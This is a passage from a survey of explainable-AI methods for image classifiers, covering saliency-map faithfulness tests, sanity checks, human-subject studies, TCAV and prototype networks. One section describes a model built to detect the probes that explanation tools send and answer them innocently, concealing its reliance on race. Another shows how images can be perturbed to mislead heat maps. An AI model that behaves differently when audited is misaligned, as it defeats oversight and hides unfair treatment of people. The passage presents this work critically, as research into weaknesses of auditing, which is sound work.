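On ImageNet photographs classified by a 50-layer ResNet, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion (0.108 versus 0.123, where lower is better) and insertion (0.727 versus 0.677, where higher is better). However, RISE builds its maps by setting parts of the picture to zero, as the deletion test does, and this similarity gives it an advantage that may have little to do with faithfulness.

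### Retraining after removal

All these scores come from pictures with holes or noise in them, which were not in the network's training data. To measure how much this matters, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from lost information.

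Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further it falls, the better the heat map.

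Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top, and removed them from the top down. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

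They then ran ROAR on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking on every collection and at every level of removal. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a standard edge-finding formula that does not use the network.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, did not help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9. Part of the difference therefore comes from how the methods treat negative values. Squaring the three basic maps without averaging lifted them slightly above random, so the finding that they are worse than random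 holds only when strong negative evidence is ranked last.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR score to the level of Grad-CAM's. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so a retrained network can fill in scattered grey dots from their surroundings but not a solid grey patch. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects. Scattered pixels don't explain why the basic maps scored worse than a random ranking, which is just as scattered. The grey pixels may have traced the object's outline, which the new networks then learned to recognise.

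A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network that the map is meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so it mainly indicates which features are informative in the dataset. Suppose every bus in the training pictures stands beside a shelter, and the original network uses only the shelter. A faithful map ranks the shelter first. Once ROAR has greyed out the shelters, the new networks learn to recognise the buses, accuracy stays high, and the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of network and the problem of redundant features, but argued that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered. That seems right, but it makes a good ROAR score more informative than a bad one.

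### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a less demanding test. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks from the output back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each block.

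Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when what the network had learned was removed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted them as passing the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when nothing the network had learned was left. An engineer using either method to look for a fault in a trained network would see much the same picture whatever the network had learned.

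In integrated gradients maps, the signs of the values became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible. With a black baseline, the method always gives black pixels a value of 0, so the shape of a white digit on a black background shows up whatever the network's weights are.

The result also depends on the measure of similarity. On SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM therefore passed less clearly than the paper's summary suggests.

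In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled "7". The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence, although the network had not learned what distinguishes one digit from another.

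Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed to the output of an edge detector, which also looks like a plausible explanation. People who see a bird's edges highlighted tend to accept them as the reason for the answer "bird", a risk with any map that outlines the main object.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why this happens. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input picture.

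A two-pixel patch, (1, 0), is enough to show the idea in a network with many copies of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond to the patch with 1 and the last two with −1, so the ReLUs block the last two. The remaining filters average to (1, 0), which is the patch. Guided backpropagation also discards filters that receive a negative signal from the layer above. In a random network, this removes about half the copies of each filter and leaves the average unchanged. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative signals, which cancel the positive ones and leave only noise.

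In a trained network the recovery is partial. The first layer's filters mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more of the background. The result is a clean drawing of the object that has little connection to the class, which is why Selvaraju and colleagues had found nearly the same picture for "dog" and "cat". According to Nie and colleagues, deconvnet does the same in networks with max pooling.

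They confirmed the theory with a photograph of a panda that they altered imperceptibly until the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

### Criticism of the sanity checks

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, the maps of a trained network and of a random one may both cover the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. On this evidence, the paper found no reason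 to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation.

These results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. A network trained to name digits may learn filters that don't respond to other shapes, and guided backpropagation would then leave those shapes out of its maps. The maps could show what the convolutional layers retain without showing why the network chose one class over another.

Adebayo and colleagues called their paper a stepping stone towards stricter tests, not a verdict on existing methods, and accepted that a map which ignores the weights might still reflect the network's architecture. Others have read more into the checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new model's weights, found that its maps changed, and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. But a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions, so passing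 the check is weak evidence that a map is right, though failing it can rule a method out for some purposes.

### Same output, different map

Other researchers looked for cases in which the map changes although the network's output does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that give identical answers. One receives pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other receives the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel. A constant in the first layer cancels the shift:

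b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where b₁ and b₂ are the constants of a unit in the two networks, w holds its weights, and m is the shift. Take a unit with one input, a weight of 2 and no constant. A pixel of 0.5 gives 1. After the shift the pixel is −0.5 and the constant is 2, so the unit computes 2 × (−0.5) + 2, which is again 1.

The gradient is 2 in both networks, but multiplying it by the input gives 1 in the original network and −1 in the shifted one. Gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, while maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changed. With a more elaborate shift, Kindermans and colleagues could make a chosen image, such as a hand-drawn cat, appear in the map of a digit.

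The two networks respond identically to each picture, so the fault here lies in the explanation, specifically in its choice of reference. A baseline of zero is a black picture for the original network and a white one for the shifted network, so the two maps are based on different comparisons. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps after the simple shift, and would do so after any such shift if the user moved the baseline along with the pictures. But the user would need to know how the data was prepared.

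Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the picture without changing the network. Their program changes each pixel slightly, in whatever direction alters the heat map most, repeats this up to 300 times, and keeps the most successful version that still gets the original label. It can shift importance away from the top-ranked pixels, move the centre of the map, or draw importance to a chosen region. The altered photographs looked the same to people, but maps from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, could all change dramatically. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about doctors using such maps to decide where to take a biopsy.

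They attribute the effect to the shape of the network's function, which has many flat pieces joined at sharp angles. The function max(x₁, x₂) has one such join. At (1, 0.99), its output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0), so all the importance goes to x₁. At (1, 1.01), the output rises only to 1.01, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), which moves all the importance to x₂. Both gradients are correct, so the gradient map accurately reflects an instability in the model itself.

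The method still determines how much of this instability a user sees. In this example, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also jump from one input to the other. Shapley values, with absent inputs set to 0, change only slightly, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.5, 0.51). Treating the slope at one point as the reason for a decision is a mistake.

Maps can also vary without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the maps from LIME and occlusion varied considerably. The paper attributes LIME's instability to a fault in the explanation method, which uses a few large segments.

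### A biased model that looks fair

LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, and an owner who wants to hide what the model does can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier with a detector that separates real records from artificial ones. The classifier decides by a sensitive attribute such as race when a record looks real, and by a harmless feature when it looks artificial.

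Many of the altered inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on combine values that rarely occur together. A detector identifies these inputs and the model applies a harmless rule to them, so the explanation shows the harmless feature used by that rule. One of the datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants.

The model is unfair by design, but the explanation methods fail to reveal this because they describe the classifier's behaviour on inputs that nobody will ever submit. The same trick should work on images, where grey segments are easy to detect. An auditor could still catch this classifier by comparing its decisions on real records. *SHLIME* (2025) attempts to defend against the trick.

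### Disagreement among methods and among tests

Users who apply several explanation methods to the same prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they met the problem in their daily work. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because a gradient and a share of the score are different quantities and can both be right. But that does little to help a user who wants to know whether the bus or the shelter mattered.

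*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could help if it makes the model's behaviour simpler. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations reflect the model, since two methods can make the same error.

Tests do not always settle such disagreements, because they can rank the methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.28 for a version of LRP. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, while deletion favours sharp ones. It prefers deletion because that test starts from a real picture.

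The other tests conflict as well. Grad-CAM's result in the ROAR column below comes from *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which used small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10:

| | ROAR | Randomised weights | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Worse than random | Passes | Map unchanged |
| Guided backpropagation | Worse than random | Fails | Map unchanged |
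| Integrated gradients | Worse than random | Mixed | Depends on baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Among the best | Passes on most measures | Not tested |

Grad-CAM has the best record here, though its maps are smooth and ROAR favours smooth maps.

The most direct solution is to build a task in which only a planted feature can determine the label. Hooker and colleagues' task with 16 features and the one using pictures with a shape and a digit are both examples. Such tasks can show that a map is wrong, which no test on ordinary photographs can do. However, they have not produced an accepted ranking of methods. The test using pictures with two objects did not distinguish gradients from guided backpropagation, although one had passed the sanity checks and the other had failed. A method that finds the planted object may also fail on a network that combines hundreds of weaker cues from a street scene, and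 researchers still have to confirm that the network uses the planted feature rather than an unintended one. A version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* presented at a workshop in 2026 still treats the lack of sound benchmarks as an open problem.

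## 2015 to 2020: tests of whether explanations help people

A heat map can pass every test run on the network and still be no help to the person looking at it. Testing whether it helps takes experiments with people, which are slow and expensive, so researchers have to decide when a cheaper test is enough.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim took up this question in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that evaluation mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and divided tests into three levels:

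- Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real users doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, usually not experts, a simplified version of the task.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a proxy for quality, such as the number of questions in a decision tree.

In a human-grounded test using the street scene, a person might choose the better of two heat maps, use an explanation to predict whether the car will brake, or say what would have to change for the car to drive on. Researchers can check the prediction against what the car does, but the choice of heat map is only an opinion.

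Proxies are easy to use, but they depend on earlier experiments. A decision tree's small size is evidence of readability only if experiments have shown that people understand small trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore considered proxies most appropriate for kinds of models already validated in experiments with people.

### Huskies in the snow

In the best-known early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom.

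They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Two predictions were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again:

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
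| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and 12 students had already suspected the snow. The snow was also easy to locate, like the source tag in the horse photographs. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites Ribeiro and colleagues' work as a good example of human-grounded evaluation.

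"Why Should I Trust You?" compared a newsgroup classifier that relied on words from message headers with one trained without many of the misleading words. The original classifier did better on newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on new web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations were good at picking the classifier that would do better on the web pages, whereas choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have favored the wrong one.

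Other workers read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. Three rounds took under 11 minutes in total, and the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. This is the strongest LIME result because it measures improvement in the classifier rather than in people's opinions of it.

### Which object, and which network?

In one of two experiments on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers heat maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so workers often chose the wrong object even with the better maps.

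In the other, 54 workers compared maps from AlexNet and VGG-16, using only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant VGG-16, the more accurate network, was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their maps help users trust the better model.

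That conclusion is doubtful because most of the preference for VGG-16 also appeared with guided backpropagation, which later failed the test with randomised weights. The workers may just have liked how VGG-16's maps looked.

### Preference, trust and performance

Some researchers measured which map people preferred and reported the result as trust. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM, had 13 people choose which method's map better described the object in each of 250 images. The new method scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the rest were ties. The paper takes this as evidence that the new maps inspire greater trust in the network. But both methods explained the same VGG-16 network, which deserved the same trust regardless of which map people preferred. *SS-CAM* (2020) drew a similar conclusion from ten people who chose among six maps.

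Trust is also different from good decisions. Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 pictures, and a user has to accept or reject each answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 80 | 96 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Explanations have raised the user's trust, from accepting 80 of the network's answers to accepting 96. The user makes the same number of correct decisions as before, but now accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 10. If those errors are missed pedestrians, the explanations have done harm.

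In *Why did my car just do that?*, Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) used a driving simulator to test spoken messages in a car that braked automatically. The messages described the action ("The car is braking"), gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), or did both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, and they drove better with it. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

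A manufacturer that relied on customer ratings would therefore choose a less safe message. However, the experiment tested how to word a message, not whether a steering network can supply a true reason.

### Predicting what a VQA model will answer

Asking people to predict a model's behavior is a harder test of explanations than asking which ones they prefer. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues ran a prediction test with 280 online workers in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). Each worker saw a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

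The first 50 images were for practice. Some workers got feedback after each practice guess, which told them whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody got feedback on the last 50 images, which supplied these results:

| | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Always making the most common guess | 58.29% | 31.43% for each question's usual answer |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
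| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

The workers learned the model's tendencies, including its language priors, from feedback. For example, they learned that it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of what the picture showed.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried three kinds of explanation: the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), attention maps over the image and question, and Grad-CAM maps. None made a statistically significant difference, whether or not the workers also got feedback.

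The Grad-CAM maps contained useful information, but people apparently couldn't extract it. A small network predicted the VQA model's failures with 73.14% accuracy from the question and the Grad-CAM map, compared with 65% from the question and ordinary image features. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

The design favoured feedback, because each worker saw the same question 100 times. Real users ask varied questions, so they would take longer to learn how a model behaves. The experiment also can't rule out a small benefit from explanations.

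In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a VQA model would answer correctly. The 10,513 trials used varied questions, excluding yes-or-no and counting ones. The participants were split into six groups of 15. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw attention maps, highlighted objects, scene descriptions or a combination. All the groups with explanations did better than the group without them, but the gain was statistically significant only when the model was wrong.

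This result is more encouraging than the 2018 one, but the number of trials makes it look more certain than it is. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, but each person contributed more than 100 trials on average. Some explanations also included image labels and descriptions written by people, so not all of their content came from the model.

Participants rated how helpful each explanation was before predicting whether the model was right. High ratings were associated with more accurate predictions when the model was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Convincing explanations may mainly have led people to predict that the model was right, which would produce this pattern. If so, helpfulness ratings would be a poor way to choose explanations for a safety system, where the model's wrong answers matter most.

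The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others, and in interviews some participants said there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted. Another group, which could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed, was more confident in its predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate.

### A clear model and its mistakes

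An explanation may fail to help because it does not accurately describe the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided that problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that adds up weighted features. Some saw the formula and its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but its predictions for typical apartments were the same in every group.

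As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On typical apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1,050,000 for all three, which made its predicted price far too high. People who could see the formula, including the bathroom weight, corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

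The cause seems to be information overload. When people estimated the prices before seeing the model, those with the visible formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the visible and hidden formulas nearly disappeared.

The experiment used tables of numbers rather than photographs, and the participants were not estate agents. The result still matters for the whole field, because the two-feature formula was readable, completely faithful and as accurate as the longer one. It improved simulatability without helping people notice a serious mistake, so a good simulatability score can't replace a test of whether people catch errors.

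### Specialists and faulty models

Training in machine learning does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted income from census data. Six used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that a person can read the curves one by one. The other five used SHAP on a more complex model.

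The researchers had planted problems in the data or asked about likely ones. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

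Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to call it ready for use. Few people in either group voiced suspicion.

The study shows that experienced users can be given an explanation, feel that they understand it, and still miss what it reveals. It can't show that the charts made people worse at finding faults, because every participant used a tool.

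Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found something similar with heat maps. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Each tester saw pictures of dogs, the classifier's labels and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready for sale. One classifier was normal. The others had a fault, such as wrong labels in the training data, random weights in the top layer or reliance on the background. These are the median ratings for three of the classifiers:

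| Heat map | Normal | Wrong training labels | Relies on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Testers rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels mostly because its answers were wrong. They rarely cited the maps. When the classifier relied on the background, most testers said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. In separate tests, the maps did highlight a planted background, so they probably contained the information for anyone who knew how to use it.

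Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on labels when they know less about the subject than most people know about dogs. The results may also differ from those of the husky experiment because Ribeiro and colleagues recruited only students who knew what a misleading correlation was.

Adebayo and colleagues also describe a study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), in which LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures.

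### Larger tests in 2022

*HIVE* (2022), by Sunnie Kim, Nicole Meister and colleagues, was one of two later studies that tested explanations for image classifiers on many more people. It tested four methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to believe that predictions were right even when they were wrong, and did not help them enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

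In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues had 1,150 participants study a classifier's predictions and then predict its output on new images. Heat maps helped people detect a classifier's reliance on background in pictures of huskies and wolves, which supports Ribeiro and colleagues' result with a far larger sample. Heat maps also helped with images of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, but did not help people understand a classifier's failures on ImageNet photographs.

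The difference between the tasks is plausible because a heat map shows only locations. It can reveal that a network relies on snow, but not why the network mistakes one object for a similar one.

### How often researchers test on people

Experiments with people have always been a small part of the field. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) remarked that few studies had used human subjects to assess explainable AI. For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods at major conferences. About one in three papers offered only selected examples as evidence, and about one in five tested the method on users.

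Ashley Suh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 also contained terms that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those included a human study, or 0.7% of the total. A keyword search can miss studies that use other terms, and many of the 18,254 papers probably did not introduce an explanation method. One in five is therefore the fairer measure of how inventors tested their own methods.

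Doshi-Velez and Kim had argued that not every paper needs a human experiment, provided that someone has checked the proxies it uses. Colin and colleagues' results suggest that this condition is often not met, since automatic faithfulness scores poorly predicted which heat maps helped their participants.

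## 2017 to 2020: concepts, prototypes and the dispute over accuracy

Heat maps show which parts of an input influence a network's output, but not what the network detects there. From 2017, researchers tried to explain outputs with concepts, such as "striped" or "bone spur". Some looked for concepts inside trained networks, while others built networks that had to use concepts to make predictions. The second approach reopened the question of whether an interpretable model must be less accurate.

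### Naming hidden units

Zeiler and Fergus had decided what a unit responded to by looking at pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgement with a measurement. They assembled a large collection of images, most of which had labels on every pixel for the object, part, material or colour it belonged to. Their method names a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
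2. Find the level of activity that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the area above that level.
4. Compare the marked areas M with the areas L that carry a concept's label: IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|, where the sums run over the images.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

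Suppose a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, the areas labelled "bus" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. Together the areas cover 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600 = 0.11. This is above the threshold of 0.04, so the unit counts as a bus detector. The threshold is lenient because two areas of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps, so most of what a "bus detector" responds to may not be a bus. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not the networks' ranking.

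They also asked online workers whether the names fitted units that people had been able to interpret. The workers accepted 71% of the names for the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet and 37% for the first. For names written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They rotated the outputs of a layer, which mixes the units without losing information. For example, a rotation could replace units a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If a responds to buses and b to trees, each mixture responds to both. The next layer can undo the mixing, so the network's answers stay the same. After a full rotation of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of concepts that had their own unit fell by 80%.

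The result shows that training tends to align concepts with single units, but that a network can be accurate without this alignment. Other comparisons in the paper fit that conclusion. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, made a network slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%) but left it with far fewer nameable units. ResNet, the deepest of the four designs compared, had the most nameable units.

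### Do the named units matter?

A name shows what a unit responds to, but the network might hardly use that unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by deletion, much as Mozer and Smolensky had done in 1988. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the damage. They then compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

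selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on buses and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

A unit's selectivity barely predicted its importance, measured by the damage done by deleting it. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network for small photographs, so more selective units tended to matter less, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, deleting selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting others. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

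The finding is a reason not to explain a network by the units that are easiest to interpret, and Morcos and colleagues extend this caution to activation maximisation. But they measured selectivity for classes and say they did not test selectivity for features. A unit that responds to the colour green may be active for pictures of most classes, so it can have low class selectivity even though *Network Dissection* could name it. Deleting single units also misses importance that two units share, just as covering one of two buses in a picture does.

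A search of single units will miss a concept that is spread over many units. Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore studied how combinations of units encode concepts. The best-known method of this kind also measures whether the concept affects the output.

### TCAV: a direction for "striped"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called their method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The user defines a concept by examples, so it need not be one that the network's developers had in mind. To ask whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", one proceeds as follows:

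1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity of all units in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activities. The vector v, of length 1 and at right angles to the boundary, points towards "striped".
4. For each zebra picture x, compute how fast the zebra score h rises as the layer's activity a moves in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
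5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

In a layer with two units, the vector for "striped" might be v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra score on one picture is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, and more "striped" activity would raise the score. On another picture the gradient might be (0.1, −0.3), which gives S = 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

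Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

A TCAV score describes a whole class, unlike most heat maps. For two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons. Thirty pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells, presumably because pictures of dumbbells often show someone holding them.

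In a controlled test of TCAV, four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on it. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then showed roughly how much it depended on the image, and TCAV scores followed this closely. Fifty online workers who saw heat maps instead of TCAV scores correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

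TCAV's score counts pictures and ignores the size of the effect, so tiny increases in 90 pictures outweigh large decreases in 10. The example pictures used to define a concept may also share something else. When Kim and colleagues fitted a direction to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, so the direction probably reflected suits. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, a later paper by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues, found that the choice of example pictures strongly affects such explanations.

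TCAV measures a finished network without changing it, so a user cannot correct the network through it. In one of the paper's examples, a network that graded eye damage from diabetes often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network gave weight in mild cases to a sign of the more serious grade. The doctor consulted for the paper wanted to tell the network to rely on that sign less, but TCAV offers no way to do this.

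### Prototypes: this looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, from Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University, objected to explaining finished networks at all. They argued that post hoc pictures do not show how a network reaches its decisions. Their own network, ProtoPNet, classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and the comparisons it displays are the ones it uses. It works in four steps:

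1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of features.
2. The network measures the squared distance d² between each patch and each prototype, which is the feature list of a patch from a training photograph.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest value over the 49 patches.
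4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each species.

With ε = 0.01, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.3, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.4 to a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these similarities would together add 10.9 to the score for "red-bellied woodpecker".

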